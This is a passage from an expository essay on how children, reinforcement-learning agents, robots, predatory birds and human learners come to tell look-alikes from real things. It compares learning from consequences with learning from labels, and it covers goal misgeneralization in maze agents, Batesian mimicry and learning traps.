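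Moll and Tomasello conclude that three-year-olds can adopt one view of an object but can't hold two conflicting views of it at once. Choosing between a chocolate bar and its imitation needs only one view of each, while the matching task needs two views of the eraser. Work with coloured filters shows a similar gap. Three-year-olds can tell which of two blue objects an adult means by "the green one" when she sees it through a yellow filter. But children younger than four and a half can't point to colour samples to show both how an object looks to them and how it looks to the adult.

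In the matching task, children pointed to the chocolate bar about as often when asked what the eraser really was (66 per cent) as when asked what it looked like (64 per cent). They seem to have ignored which question they were asked, so the 64 per cent isn't evidence that they understood the question about looks. A child who always repeated an answer would average 50 per cent over the two questions, and these children averaged 49. The habit of repeating answers, which Deák and colleagues describe, could therefore explain the failure without any deeper limit, but it can't explain why children in the choosing task, who also faced two requests about the same two objects, averaged about 65 per cent.

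That success was modest too. If some children knew the answer and the rest guessed, only about a quarter to two fifths of them had to know it to produce scores of 62 and 69 per cent. Rice and colleagues had also found in 1997 that children between three and three and a half did better on the standard questions when a real rock and an ordinary sponge were on the table, even though the children still had to hold two views of one object. Moll and Tomasello admit that they can't say exactly why the extra objects helped.

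### What the child learned by touching

In nearly all these experiments, the child had already used the object or watched someone use it. A three-year-old who picks the sponge to wipe a table is relying on what they learned a minute earlier about that particular sponge. So children can act on correct knowledge of an object while giving the wrong spoken answer, but that doesn't mean they could have recognized the imitation by sight.

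Moll and Tomasello's preliminary test suggests the opposite. They showed the imitations to 17 other three-year-olds who hadn't handled them, and the children took them all for the real thing, except for one child who recognised a bag of stone-like sweets as sweets. Three-year-olds do much better with ordinary toys, most of which are much less careful copies than the eraser. *Ontological Constraints in Children's Inductive Inferences* reports that Bunce and Harris found children of this age good at telling real things from toys.

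Children can sometimes learn from an adult, without touching an object, that it isn't what it looks like. In *More than Meets the Eye*, Lane et al. (2014) showed children aged three to six a familiar object, such as a rock, and told them it was something else, such as soap. Children were more willing to believe this if they had a firm understanding of the difference between appearance and reality, or if the adult mentioned that the object wasn't what it looked like.

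A child who handles an imitation, or is told what it is, learns about that one object. To test whether either experience prepares children for new look-alikes, an experimenter would have to let one group handle several imitations and tell another group what the same imitations were. Both groups would then have to judge new imitations by sight alone. Moll and Tomasello's experiments tested children only on the objects they had handled.

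### Reaching into pictures and climbing into toy cars

Younger children's errors show in their actions. Judy DeLoache and her colleagues reported in 1998 that nine-month-old infants touched realistic colour photographs and sometimes seemed to try to pick up the objects shown. By about 19 months, children mostly pointed at the pictures instead. Other researchers have since questioned whether the infants were trying to grasp the objects or only exploring the surface of the page. In the latter case, they were finding out what a picture is, not mistaking it for the object.

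Toddlers sometimes try to use miniature things as if they were full-sized, such as by sitting on a doll's chair or getting into a toy car far too small for a foot. Psychologists call this a scale error. *Understanding Why Children Commit Scale Errors* reports that about half of the children aged 18 to 30 months in DeLoache's original study made at least one. The errors are most common at around age two. The children don't appear to be pretending. *The Relationship Between Children's Scale Error Production and Play Patterns* describes them as trying in earnest, without the "knowing smile" that goes with pretence.

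Children sometimes make scale errors, such as trying to climb into a toy car that fits in the hand. The toy isn't a deceptive object, since its size is plainly visible. One proposed explanation is that seeing a car prompts the usual action and the child fails to suppress it. Another is that the child's concept of size is still immature. If the first explanation is right, a child could know that the car is tiny and still try to climb in, so a scale error isn't clear evidence that the child thinks the toy is a real car.

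The measured frequency of scale errors depends heavily on how researchers look for them. In the usual procedure, children play with large toys before the experimenter brings in miniature ones, so they have just practised the action that will fail. In a task of this kind, 34 of 75 children aged 15 to 35 months made scale errors, according to Ishibashi and Uehara's (2022) *Corrigendum*, which corrected the figures in their earlier paper. When other researchers watched children play with miniature toys in preschool classrooms over three months, nearly half never made one. Roughly half of the children in each setting therefore made an error, but those in the classrooms had three months to do so. The number of children who have ever made a scale error is thus a poor guide to how often a toy car produces one.

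Each failed attempt also shows the child that the action doesn't work, because the child doesn't fit. These attempts decline after the age of two, as we'd expect if children learned from them. But self-control and the understanding of size improve over the same period, so we can't tell from the age pattern alone how much each contributes.

### Real guns and toy guns

A child can't safely find out whether a gun is real by trying to fire it. Nearly 50 children and teenagers are shot each day in the United States, often because a child has found a loaded and unsecured gun, according to *Effect of Exposure to Gun Violence in Video Games*. A child who mistakes a real gun for a toy makes a false acceptance into the category "toy", and may discover the error only after someone has been shot.

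Kiesha Fraser Doh and her colleagues surveyed 297 pairs of children and caregivers at paediatric emergency departments. Most caregivers and most children were confident that the child could tell a real gun from a toy (Emory University, 2018). But fewer than half of the children could do so in photographs. The result was much the same whether or not their parents owned guns or had talked to them about gun safety (MDedge News, *Most kids can't tell real firearms from toy guns*, 2018).

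Children might identify a gun more accurately by handling it than by looking at a photograph, which doesn't convey its weight or the feel of its metal. But they would have to pick up a possibly real gun to find out, and they may still be unable to tell. Trauma Survivors Network's *Unrealistic Expectations of Children's Capabilities with Guns* describes a study in which boys aged 8 to 12 came across a real handgun, and half of them were unsure whether it was a toy. They were well past the age at which children pass the sponge task, but knowing that an object may not be what it looks like doesn't help a child tell what it is.

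In *Appalachian Caregiver Perspectives on Childhood Gun Safety in the Home*, some caregivers described showing younger children real and toy guns to teach them to tell the two apart. This resembles training a classifier on hard negatives, and it has the same weakness, because the next toy may differ from a real gun in some other way. It may also make children more confident without making them more accurate.

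A safer rule is to leave every gun alone and tell an adult. As with the doubtful mushrooms, a child who avoids them all doesn't need to tell the dangerous from the harmless. But it is hard to get young children to follow the rule, and small studies of safety training with four- and five-year-olds have had mixed success, according to the review *Firearm injury and young children*. Children also respond differently when asked what they would do if they saw a gun than when they find a realistic one that researchers have hidden. A correct answer therefore doesn't guarantee safe behaviour, whereas in the sponge task children may use an object correctly even when they describe it wrongly.

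*Unintentional Firearm Injury Deaths Among Children and Adolescents Aged 0–17 Years* covers American deaths from 2003 to 2021. Most of the deaths happened in homes, and victims aged five and under were especially likely to have shot themselves. The paper's main recommendation is that adults keep guns locked, unloaded and away from their ammunition, which protects children whether or not they think the gun is a toy.

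## Artificial agents and robots that learn from outcomes

A simulated agent can try any action on any object without getting hurt, unlike a child who finds a gun, and its designers know everything it has seen. Experiments show that such agents can learn from consequences to divide a category that looked uniform, provided that the outcomes differ and the difference is visible. But when two cues predict the reward equally well, learning from reward does not favor the one the designers intended.

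### Splitting a class when its outcomes differ

Wang and Laird's simulated hunter started with ready-made visual categories. In *Interactive Selection of Visual Features through Reinforcement Learning*, Jodogne and Piater designed an agent that starts with one class for all images and divides it only when necessary. If the same action in response to images in one class sometimes brings a reward and sometimes a punishment, the agent is probably missing a visual difference between them.

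A fuller version of the method, which Jodogne and Piater (2011) describe in *Closed-Loop Learning of Visual Control Policies*, first estimates the value of each action in each class. It then goes back over the agent's experience and calculates how far each outcome differed from the estimate:

surprise = reward + γ × value of the best action in the next class − estimated value of the action taken

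Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the world involves no chance and no class mixes images that lead to different outcomes, every surprise is zero. The agent therefore treats a class as mixed when the surprises for any action vary by more than a set amount.

To split a mixed class, the agent collects small visual features from the class's images, such as corners and patches of texture. For each feature, it groups the surprises by whether the image they came from has that feature. It chooses the feature that leaves the least variance within the two groups, and uses a statistical test to reject splits that could easily be due to chance. The agent then estimates the values again and looks for more mixed classes.

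Suppose an agent with a single class for mushrooms has eaten ten of them. Six were edible and earned +1, and four were toxic and earned −1. The average is 0.2, so the surprise is +0.8 for each edible mushroom and −1.2 for each toxic one. Three of the toxic mushrooms had warts, and the fourth had lost its warts in the rain. Half of the edible mushrooms and half of the toxic ones had red caps.

| Split | Variance with the feature | Variance without it | Weighted average |
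|---|---|---|---|
| No split | – | – | 0.96 |
| Red cap | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Warts | 0 | 0.49 | 0.34 |

The agent splits the class by warts and ignores the colour of the cap. The class without warts still contains the rain-washed mushroom, so the agent looks for another feature that separates it from the edible ones. If the images contain no such feature, the class stays mixed.

Jodogne and Piater first tried the method on images in a small maze, where each cell showed a picture of a different object. The agent earned 100 points for reaching the exit and lost 1 for every other move. It learned to separate pictures that called for different moves, but it never separated a duck from a boat, or a hamburger from a wooden toy, because the right move was the same within each pair. Jodogne and Piater consider this desirable, and it is desirable for escaping the maze. But an agent that learns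 this way has no reason to separate a cow from a cow-shaped mug until they call for different actions.

The 2011 experiments included photographs of a university campus, taken in four directions from each of 11 places. The agent trained on 18 photographs of each view and was then shown six new ones. It chose a wrong move for 0.1 per cent of the training photographs but for 8 per cent of the new ones. It had created 281 classes for 44 views, so some of its splits must have relied on incidental details of particular photographs. When Jodogne and Piater let it merge classes with similar values and the same best actions, the number of classes fell to 59 and the error on new photographs fell to 4.5 per cent.

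The new photographs showed familiar places, so this was not a test of new look-alikes. The agent also learned from a record of random moves, so it did not face the problem of selective feedback.

### When two cues earn the same reward

An agent can't discover that it has learned the wrong category if acting on that category always brings a reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. They then tested it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line instead. The agent went to the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem.

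This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent acts competently but pursues a goal other than the intended one. If the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, the yellow gem is a look-alike that shares only the line's colour. But the reward never favoured lines over yellow objects during training, and labelling the yellow line "correct" in every maze would have left the same ambiguity. The result therefore shows that reward doesn't remove an ambiguity in the training examples, but not that reward works worse than labels.

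Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in the test. The program shrank each picture from 512 to 64 pixels a side before passing it to the agent, which made the line disappear about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time. Some of the agent's apparent preference for yellow may therefore be a preference for the object it could see.

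The researchers built a smaller maze in which both objects were always visible and had pure colours. Training an agent took 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000. The first 100 learned to find a yellow line and differed only in their random seed, the number that determines an agent's initial weights and the mazes it trains on. They then tested each agent in the same 1,000 mazes. An agent heading for one object stepped on the other by accident about 20 per cent of the time, so choosing an object in 80 per cent of mazes counted as a full preference.

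Most of the agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment, though several had no preference. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line while others still chose the gem. The agents had been trained the same way, and most still navigated well.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute this result to a difference in how the agents and people see colours. An agent receives a picture as separate amounts of red, green and blue. Yellow is a full amount of both red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line equally well by its red or its green. On a black background, which of the two it uses determines what it can see in the test.

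| Colour channel the agent relies on | Red line and yellow gem | Green line and yellow gem |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Both visible | Only the gem visible |
| Green | Only the gem visible | Both visible |

To check this, the researchers trained 100 more agents on black backgrounds. An agent's preference between a green and a red line shows which colour channel it relies on. This preference accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in how often the agents chose the yellow gem over the red line. The agents' apparent choice between colour and shape is therefore partly an arbitrary choice of channel.

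However, the channel can't be the whole explanation. A green line and a yellow gem are equally bright in the green channel, so an agent that prefers the line must also be using something else, perhaps its shape. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, as if it had learned about both colour and shape. Another 100 agents trained on a red line, which is visible in only one channel on a black background. About half of them still chose a yellow line and the rest a red gem, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they can't explain why.

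In look-alike tests, the variation between agents matters more than the average. Two agents can earn the same reward in training and then make opposite choices, so a test of one agent is weak evidence about the effect of its training method. The researchers later trained 512 agents to find a white line, and only one of them was both highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

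Adding exceptions to the training can resolve the ambiguity. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level. When they then moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced this error. Exceptions worked less well in a maze where the goal was a piece of cheese in the top right corner. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese could be anywhere in quite a large region around it.

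One likely reason for the difference is that an agent that goes to the corner first loses only a few steps if the cheese is nearby, whereas one that runs past the coin loses the whole reward. If so, an agent learns most from a look-alike when mistaking it for the real thing loses a lot of reward. A child would learn very little from a toy car that provided most of the fun of a real one.

### Learning words by walking up to things

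Colour also had an advantage over shape in Hill, Clark and colleagues' (2017) *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*. In a simulated room with two objects, their agent received a single word, such as "pencil" or "blue", and had to find the matching object and bump into it. It earned 10 points for the right object and lost 10 for the wrong one.

The researchers then adapted the experiment in which Landau, Smith and Jones had asked children to extend the word "dax". They taught the agent a made-up word that always accompanied the same kind of object, such as a black pencil. Neither black things nor pencils appeared in any other part of the training, so the word could have referred to the colour or the shape. In the test, the agent heard the word and had to choose between a blue pencil and a black fork.

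The choice depended on which other words the agent had learned. After learning eight colour words, it strongly favoured the object with the same colour, and it also favoured colour after learning eight colour words and eight shape words. It developed a clear preference for shape only when it learned 20 shape words and no colour words. Hill and colleagues suggest that colour is easier to learn because it is directly available in the picture, while the network has to work out shape from many points. The last two conditions differ in both the number of shape words and the presence of colour words, so they don't show which mattered more.

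The agents' learning curves also come from the best five of 16 runs with different settings. Choosing the best runs is a reasonable way to find out what an agent can learn, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek's results suggest that the discarded runs might have shown different preferences.

Reward doesn't seem to be necessary for this kind of bias. *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018) reports that networks trained with labels also develop a shape bias, from relatively few categories and examples. The labels named objects by shape, as Hill and colleagues' 20 words did. In both experiments, learners came to favour the property that had determined the right answer during training.

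In a later version, *Simulating Early Word Learning in Situated Connectionist Agents*, Hill, Clark and colleagues (2020) suggest that children's shape bias likewise reflects how common and useful shape categories are in their lives. The agents' behavior is consistent with this but can't establish it, since children also handle objects, while the agents could only bump into them. An agent that earned points for bumping into anything shaped like a pencil would gain nothing by rejecting an eraser made to look like one.

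### What reward leads a network to discard

Sorting by one property can make a network lose information about the others. In *A Computational Model of Representation Learning in the Brain Cortex*, Granato, Cartoni and colleagues (2021) tested this with 64 pictures of simple figures, one for every combination of four colours, four shapes and four sizes. The network had to give one of four responses according to colour, shape or size, and earned a reward between 0 and 1 depending on how close its response was to the correct one.

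The researchers trained one of its inner layers with a mixture of two methods. The first was unsupervised learning, which uses neither labels nor rewards and here adjusts the layer so that the network can reconstruct the picture from it. The second was learning from reward. Each unit in the layer switches on or off at random with a certain probability, and the network changes each of its weights in proportion to:

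(reward − expected reward) × (unit's output − its probability of being on) × input

Suppose a unit has a 0.3 probability of switching on, and it switches on (output 1) when its input is 1. If the expected reward is 0.6 and the actual reward is 0.9, the product is (0.9 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.3) × 1 = 0.21, so the unit becomes more likely to switch on for similar pictures. If the actual reward were only 0.3, the product would be −0.21 and the unit would become less likely to switch on for them.

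The table shows the average final reward when the layer had only ten units. The output layer always learned from reward, even in the first column.

| Sorting rule | Inner layer learns without reward | Mixture with the most reward | Inner layer learns from reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Shape | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Size | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

Without reward, the layer captured colour well, because differences in colour affect a large part of each picture, but it had little room left for shape and size. Reward made it keep whichever property was needed. The version without reward averaged 0.81 across the three rules with ten units and 0.92 with 50. The best mixture with 50 units scored 0.95. Reward therefore helped most when the network had too few units to keep all three properties.

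Granato and colleagues then had the network reconstruct the pictures. After it had learned to sort by colour under strong reward, it produced coloured blobs without a recognisable shape. After it had learned to sort by shape, it produced typical shapes without their original colour or size. The layer lost more information about the pictures the more it relied on reward.

This loss makes current decisions simpler but may cause trouble with look-alikes. If a network has learned to treat all red things alike, and red squares then become dangerous, its inner layer may no longer contain the information it needs to avoid them. Granato and colleagues expect such layers to adapt poorly to new tasks, though they didn't test this. They also measured performance on the same 64 pictures used in training, so the experiment provides no evidence about new objects. Some unsupervised learning could help with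 later tasks, since it preserves differences that don't matter yet.

### Robots that lift, shake and listen

The agents described so far could only look at an object and approach it. A robot can also find out how heavy an object is, whether it gives way under pressure and what it sounds like. In *Interactive Object Recognition Using Proprioceptive and Auditory Feedback* by Sinapov, Bergquist and colleagues (2011), a robot lifted, shook, dropped, crushed and pushed 50 household objects, including bottles, cups and toys. It learned to recognise them from sounds and the forces in its own joints, without using its camera.

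A robot can identify objects much more accurately by examining them in several ways. Sinapov and Stoytchev had a robot grasp, shake, drop, push and tap 36 objects and identify them by sound alone. It was right 73 per cent of the time after one action and 99 per cent after all five.

*Grounding semantic categories in behavioral interactions* (Sinapov, Schenck and colleagues, 2014) extended the approach to 100 objects in 20 categories, such as wicker baskets. The robot used nine actions and recorded what it saw, heard and felt. The paper reports that choosing actions for the information they were likely to provide halved the time the robot needed to classify a new object. Testing a doubtful mushroom before eating it follows the same principle, but the robot had several tests to choose from.

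Some of the robots' objects were difficult or impossible to tell apart by sight. In *Learning Relational Object Categories Using Behavioral Exploration and Multimodal Perception*, Sinapov, Schenck and Stoytchev (2014) used 36 objects that varied in colour, weight and contents. A camera can't distinguish two closed containers that have the same colour but different contents, while shaking them may reveal the difference at once.

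But people supplied the category labels for these robots, whereas a mushroom picker learns categories from consequences. The robots used sounds and forces as additional evidence for choosing between the labels. A robot that recognises a full bottle by its weight has more information about the bottle, but a teacher still told it which bottles were full. The experiments show the benefit of extra senses but don't isolate any benefit of learning from outcomes.

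Another robot came closer to forming categories from outcomes. It explored ten containers with a small block, and each container was sometimes upright and sometimes upside down. It then grouped the containers by how they and the block moved together, using the movement to form the categories rather than as extra evidence for labels someone else had supplied. A bucket has the same material, colour and much the same outline when it is turned over, but it carries a block along inside it only when upright.

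Touch could also improve how a robot judges new objects by sight. After squeezing many objects, a robot might learn that a certain sheen goes with hardness, and so distinguish a ceramic cow from a stuffed one without touching either. This works only for properties that leave a visible sign. Robots have learned to predict an object's hardness from a picture much better than they have learned to predict whether it will make a noise.

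### Rewarding a vision-language model

Vision-language models can also learn from reward after their main training, as Marsili and colleagues' model did. Even a reward that depends only on whether an answer matches a label changes how strongly a model learns from each example, which matters especially for look-alikes.

Suppose a model must answer "animal" or "object", and it earns 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one. If p is the probability that it gives the right answer, its average reward is also p. Training on a label increases the logarithm of p, whereas training on reward increases p itself. By the rules of calculus, this gives:

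average change from reward = p × change from the label

For the cow-shaped mug in the two-cue example, the classifier gave "object" a probability of only 0.025. Training on the label "object" would change the score for that answer in proportion to 0.975. Training on reward would change it in proportion to 0.024 on average, a fortieth as much, because the model rarely chooses the right answer and so is rarely rewarded for it. Labels therefore have their strongest effect on the look-alikes that a model misclassifies most confidently, where reward has very little effect.

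Developers often have a model answer the same question several times and compare each answer's reward with the average. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25, so training strengthens the right answers by 0.75 and weakens the wrong ones by 0.25. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing, which would happen 82 per cent of the time for the cow-shaped mug. Asking for more answers, or encouraging unusual ones, would make a right answer more likely but take more computation.

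A reward of 0 is also less informative when there are more possible answers. With two, it means the other answer was right, but with 1,000 it rules out only one, while a label identifies the right answer immediately. Reward is therefore better suited to teaching a model to tell two similar kinds apart than to teaching it a long list of names from scratch.

This calculation is compatible with Marsili and colleagues' finding that reward worked better than imitation, because their imitation training used another model's explanations rather than training directly on the correct answer. Their model was also right about half the time on household objects before training. If it was about equally unsure of most pairs, it would have tried the right answer often enough to learn from the reward.

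### Acting on an object or only looking at it

No published experiment appears to have trained one group of artificial learners on labels and another on consequences, with the same look-alikes and the same opportunities to inspect them. *Behavior Is Everything* (Hay, Stark and colleagues, 2018) provides the closest comparison. It used a simple two-dimensional world with containers and similar-looking objects that weren't containers, such as ones with holes in them.

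An agent in this world could see only the nine points closest to it. It could move around, touch things and push some of them. It then had to signal whether, for example, it was inside a container, earning +1 for a correct signal and −1 for a wrong one. For comparison, the researchers used labels to train an ordinary network that saw the whole scene at once but couldn't act.

| Learner | Average accuracy on the main classification tasks (%) |
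|---|---|
| Network that only looked | 79.9 |
| Agent trained on each task separately | 74.5 |
| Agent that reused skills from a shared set of earlier tasks | 80.2 |
| Agent that reused skills from earlier tasks chosen for it | 84.9 |

These tasks also included questions about the number and position of objects, where seeing the whole scene helps considerably. The agents clearly did better than the network on containers and their look-alikes. Their advantage was particularly large on a separate set of tasks that required telling movable objects from fixed ones. An agent can easily find out whether an object moves by pushing it, but this may be impossible to see in a still picture.

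The agents' behaviour suggests that they succeeded by examining the parts that make a container work rather than relying on its general outline, much as a child might check the head of a hammer. To check whether it was in a container, one agent moved down to find a surface and then looked for a corner on each side. In another task, it had to get into a container. It entered a look-alike first, found that a corner was missing, and moved on to the real container.

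But the agents had several advantages besides learning from reward. They could examine an object from different positions, and those that reused earlier skills had more training. Hay and colleagues reported the best of five runs for each method and, for the most successful agents, chose the best of up to three sets of earlier tasks. Most importantly, the reward on these classification tasks came from a hidden label for whether the object was a container. An agent could have made the same movements and learned the answer directly from a teacher.

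A useful control would be to train a network with labels on recordings of everything the agents saw as they moved. If the network recognised the look-alikes as well as the agents did, the agents' advantage would come from inspecting the objects. Reward could still have helped by teaching the agents which parts to inspect, a skill that a network trained on finished recordings does not need to learn.

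## Animals and people that learn look-alikes from consequences

A bird that pecks at a wasp may get stung, but if it avoids every striped insect, it may go hungry. Hoverflies have no sting, but many have yellow and black bands like a wasp's, so birds that have learned to avoid wasps may avoid them too. Biologists call this protection Batesian mimicry. The harmless species is the mimic, and the harmful species it resembles is its model.

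Poor mimics are common, which suggests that learning from consequences doesn't make predators hard to fool. If it did, hungry birds would find out that poor mimics are good to eat, and the mimics shouldn't survive for long. *Poor mimics can succeed as long as they mimic the right trait* (2014) explains that a mimic may differ from its model in body shape, size or the arrangement of its colours and still put predators off. The predators either can't see these differences or see them but don't use them.

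### Printed insects between a fly and a wasp

Most earlier experiments on mimicry used real insects or crude substitutes such as coloured squares, according to Popular Science's *Flies disguised as wasps can’t fool birds*. Squares leave out most of what a bird sees. Real insects come only in the forms that have evolved, so a researcher who wants to test whether a slightly better or worse mimic would survive may not find one.

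In *How 3D-Printed Insects, Curious Birds and Clever Spiders...*, Taylor, Davidson and colleagues describe how they made artificial insects for a 2025 study in *Nature*. They blended three-dimensional images of real flies and wasps on a computer to create intermediate forms, then printed these in full colour. They could also vary colour, size, pattern and shape separately. The printed insects had no sting and no food value, so the birds had to learn from experience which ones were worth attacking.

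The birds learned to use very small differences in appearance, and were better at using differences in colour and size than in pattern and shape. The team found no special protection for mimics that looked a little like several harmful species at once. Some invertebrate predators, especially crab spiders and mantises, were much less discriminating than the birds. A poor mimic could therefore survive where its main predators are spiders and mantises, even if birds could tell it from a wasp.

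These results rule out poor eyesight as a general explanation for why birds leave imperfect mimics alone, but they only show what birds can learn under favourable conditions. The printed insects kept still and didn't buzz, and the birds met the same few kinds repeatedly, with few distractions. A wild bird may see a hoverfly for only a second before the insect flies off. Taylor and colleagues also point to the predator's motivation, since a well-fed bird loses little by leaving alone an insect it is unsure about.

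### Why a poor imitation can be enough

Chittka and Osorio (2007), in *Cognitive Dimensions of Predator Responses to Imperfect Mimicry?*, suggest that the way predators learn may fully protect some partial mimics, even though the predators can tell these mimics from the insects they resemble. Such mimics would have no need to evolve a closer resemblance. Chittka and Osorio also consider whether predators might avoid stripes from birth. Some such inborn preferences exist, but they are usually weak and experience easily overrides them.

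In *Stimulus salience as an explanation for imperfect mimicry*, Kazemi and colleagues (2014) trained blue tits to tell good artificial prey from bad. The prey had three obvious traits: a colour, a pattern and a shape. The birds were then offered mimics that shared only one trait with the bad prey. They avoided mimics that had only the bad prey's colour about as much as they avoided perfect mimics. Mimics that shared only the pattern or only the shape got no protection.

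The birds could see and learn all three traits when each was tested separately, but they learned colour fastest. Kazemi and colleagues conclude that colour was more salient (it had more influence on learning) and that it overshadowed the other two.

A standard rule from the psychology of learning, which Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972, shows how overshadowing works. Each trait has a strength, which starts at zero, and the bird adds up the strengths of all the traits it sees to predict how bad the prey is. After each attack, the strengths change:

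change in a trait's strength = salience × (outcome − total strength of the traits present)

Suppose the outcome is 1 for bad prey and 0 for good prey, and the salience is 0.4 for colour and 0.1 each for pattern and shape. After the first attack on bad prey, colour has a strength of 0.4 and the others have 0.1 each, so the total prediction is 0.6. This is 0.4 short of the outcome, so on the next attack colour gains 0.16 and the others gain 0.04 each. If this continues until the prediction is perfect, colour ends at 0.67 and the others at 0.17 each. A bird that avoids anything above 0.5 will then avoid a mimic that shares only the colour and attack one that shares only the pattern.

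Pattern alone would take seven attacks to pass a strength of 0.5, whereas colour alone would take two. The bird can therefore learn the pattern, but it has little reason to when colour is available. Likewise, the two-cue classifier made little use of surface because outline had already removed most of the error.

One attack on the colour mimic could correct the bird's mistake. The bird would learn that the mimic is good prey, and the strength of colour would fall by 0.27, to 0.40. It would then attack the mimic again but still avoid the bad prey it resembles, whose three traits have a combined strength of 0.73. But the bird's prediction keeps it from making that first attack, so the strength of colour stays at 0.67.

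If salience is the explanation, changing the salience of a trait should change how closely a mimic has to resemble its model. In *Multi-trait mimicry and the relative salience of individual traits*, blue tits learned that prey with a black trait and a blue trait contained no food, while prey in shades of green, brown and grey contained food. When the birds found black and blue about equally salient, a mimic needed both traits to be safe. When blue was more salient, blue alone was enough. This experiment provides stronger evidence than the first because the researchers changed the salience instead of inferring it afterwards from what the birds had learned.

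Birds that attacked the empty prey in this experiment only wasted some effort. Real wasps can sting, so birds should be even less willing to test an insect that might be one.

Colour isn't always the dominant trait. Taylor (2017) notes that salience depends on the setting and on the predator's senses and earlier experience, although experiments with birds generally find that colour matters most and that birds use pattern when colour is uninformative. People also rely heavily on colour to tell mimics from models, perhaps more than they should. The maze agents that went to a yellow gem instead of a red line had a similar preference, though partly because of how they received the picture.

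Mimics are under little or no pressure to become more accurate in traits that predators overlook, so the surviving mimics roughly show which cues their predators use. Hoverflies, for example, inherited the features that kept their ancestors from being eaten. Toys and statues are different because their makers choose which features to copy.

The number of other species around also affects how carefully predators tell prey apart. In *Signal categorization by foraging animals depends on ecological diversity*, Kikuchi and colleagues (2019) had people play the predator in a virtual ecosystem and learn which prey were profitable. People were more likely to sort prey by one key trait when there were more kinds and when the kinds were more equally common, even though this led to mistakes. Learning the value of every kind separately takes many trials, so a predator that meets hundreds of kinds of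 insect may do better with a simple rule that is usually right. Laboratory tests with two or three kinds of prey will therefore tend to make predators look more discriminating than they are in the wild.

### Learning from another bird's mistake

Predators can also learn from consequences that other predators suffer. The University of Cambridge describes an experiment in which blue tits and great tits watched a video of another bird reacting with disgust to a paper packet marked with a conspicuous square. Both species then ate fewer of the disgusting packets when they had the choice.

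Another bird's disgust works much like a label, because a bird that sees it can learn about a kind of prey without tasting it. In principle, a bird could also unlearn a mistaken avoidance by watching another bird eat a hoverfly, but the effect in the Cambridge report is to increase avoidance.

Watching others may only partly free people from a false belief, because of what they infer about the rule the others are following. *Decision rule inference limits social escape from learning traps*, a 2025 preprint by Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis listed in Gureckis Lab's *Publications*, argues this, as its title indicates.

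### A false rule that never seems to fail

A learner who stops trying things too early can fall into a learning trap. Rich and Gureckis (2018) studied how this happens to people in *The limits of learning*. The best-known example is the hot stove effect. Someone has one bad meal at a usually good restaurant, never goes back, and so never finds out that the meal was an exception. In *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, Rich and Gureckis (2015) point out that earlier work generally attributed the effect to chance, with a single option happening to turn out badly the first time.

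Slides from the Becker Friedman Institute (2025) give a simplified version of the task. People see packages one at a time and decide whether to open each one. Opening a package that is both blue and square loses 1 point, opening any other package earns 1 point, and leaving a package alone earns nothing. The trap in this task does not depend on bad luck, because the same kind of package always gives the same result.

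Suppose someone opens a blue square package, loses a point and concludes that blue packages are bad. The table shows what happens next if half the packages are blue and half are red, with each colour divided equally between squares and circles.

| Package | Payoff if opened | What someone who avoids blue does | What they learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | −1 | Leaves it | Nothing |
| Blue circle | +1 | Leaves it | Nothing |
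| Red square | +1 | Opens it | It pays |
| Red circle | +1 | Opens it | It pays |

This person misses a third of the good packages because blue circles look like the bad ones. The rule still seems perfect, because every package they open earns points. They earn an average of 0.5 points per package, compared with 0.75 for someone who knows the true rule. Someone who opened everything without thinking would also earn 0.5, so the false rule is no better than having no rule.

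In the experiment, people who learned only about the packages they opened tended to behave as if only one feature mattered, while people who also learned what the unopened packages contained tended to use both. Rich and Gureckis found that this trap of relying on one feature was hard to prevent, even with changes that should have helped. They also asked people at the end what they had paid attention to.

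Selective attention makes this trap worse than caution alone would. Someone who has decided that only colour matters may stop noticing shape, so even an accidental success with a blue circle could look like a fluke. Ignoring most features usually speeds learning when many are irrelevant, but here the learner ignores the feature that would correct the mistake.

Both groups in this experiment acted and earned points, so it doesn't directly compare learning from consequences with learning from labels. But feedback on every package gives the same information as a teacher who names each one, and the people who received it learned a more accurate rule that used two surface cues. People who got feedback only on the packages they approached relied on a single cue. This is evidence against the simplest version of the hypothesis that learning a category from consequences makes learners harder to fool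 with look-alikes.

Escaping the trap can involve little or no loss. In the simplified task, half of the blue packages are good, so someone who opened them at random would break even on average. The person in the trap doesn't know this and expects to lose a point each time. If the penalty for a bad package were 3 points instead of 1, someone who opened blue packages until they found a good one would lose 2 points on average. The true rule earns an extra 0.25 points per package, so they would make up the loss after eight more packages if they drew the right conclusion from the first blue circle. If the penalty were 100 points, they would need almost 400 more packages. Because eating a poisonous mushroom can be so harmful, a mushroom picker who refuses to experiment may be acting sensibly even if they are in a trap.

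### Children explore more and pay for it

Liquin and Gopnik (2022), in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task*, used a learning trap to compare children with adults. As in the package task, a cautious learner could avoid losses but reach the wrong conclusion, and finding the true rule meant risking some losses. In three studies, preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults and were better at working out how the task worked. In The Wall Street Journal's *Why Children Learn Better Than Adults*, Gopnik adds that this had a drawback, since children kept trying things that adults had learned to avoid.

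In the third study, the children explored more than the adults even though they, too, predicted that exploring would lead to losses. Those who explored more also learned more.

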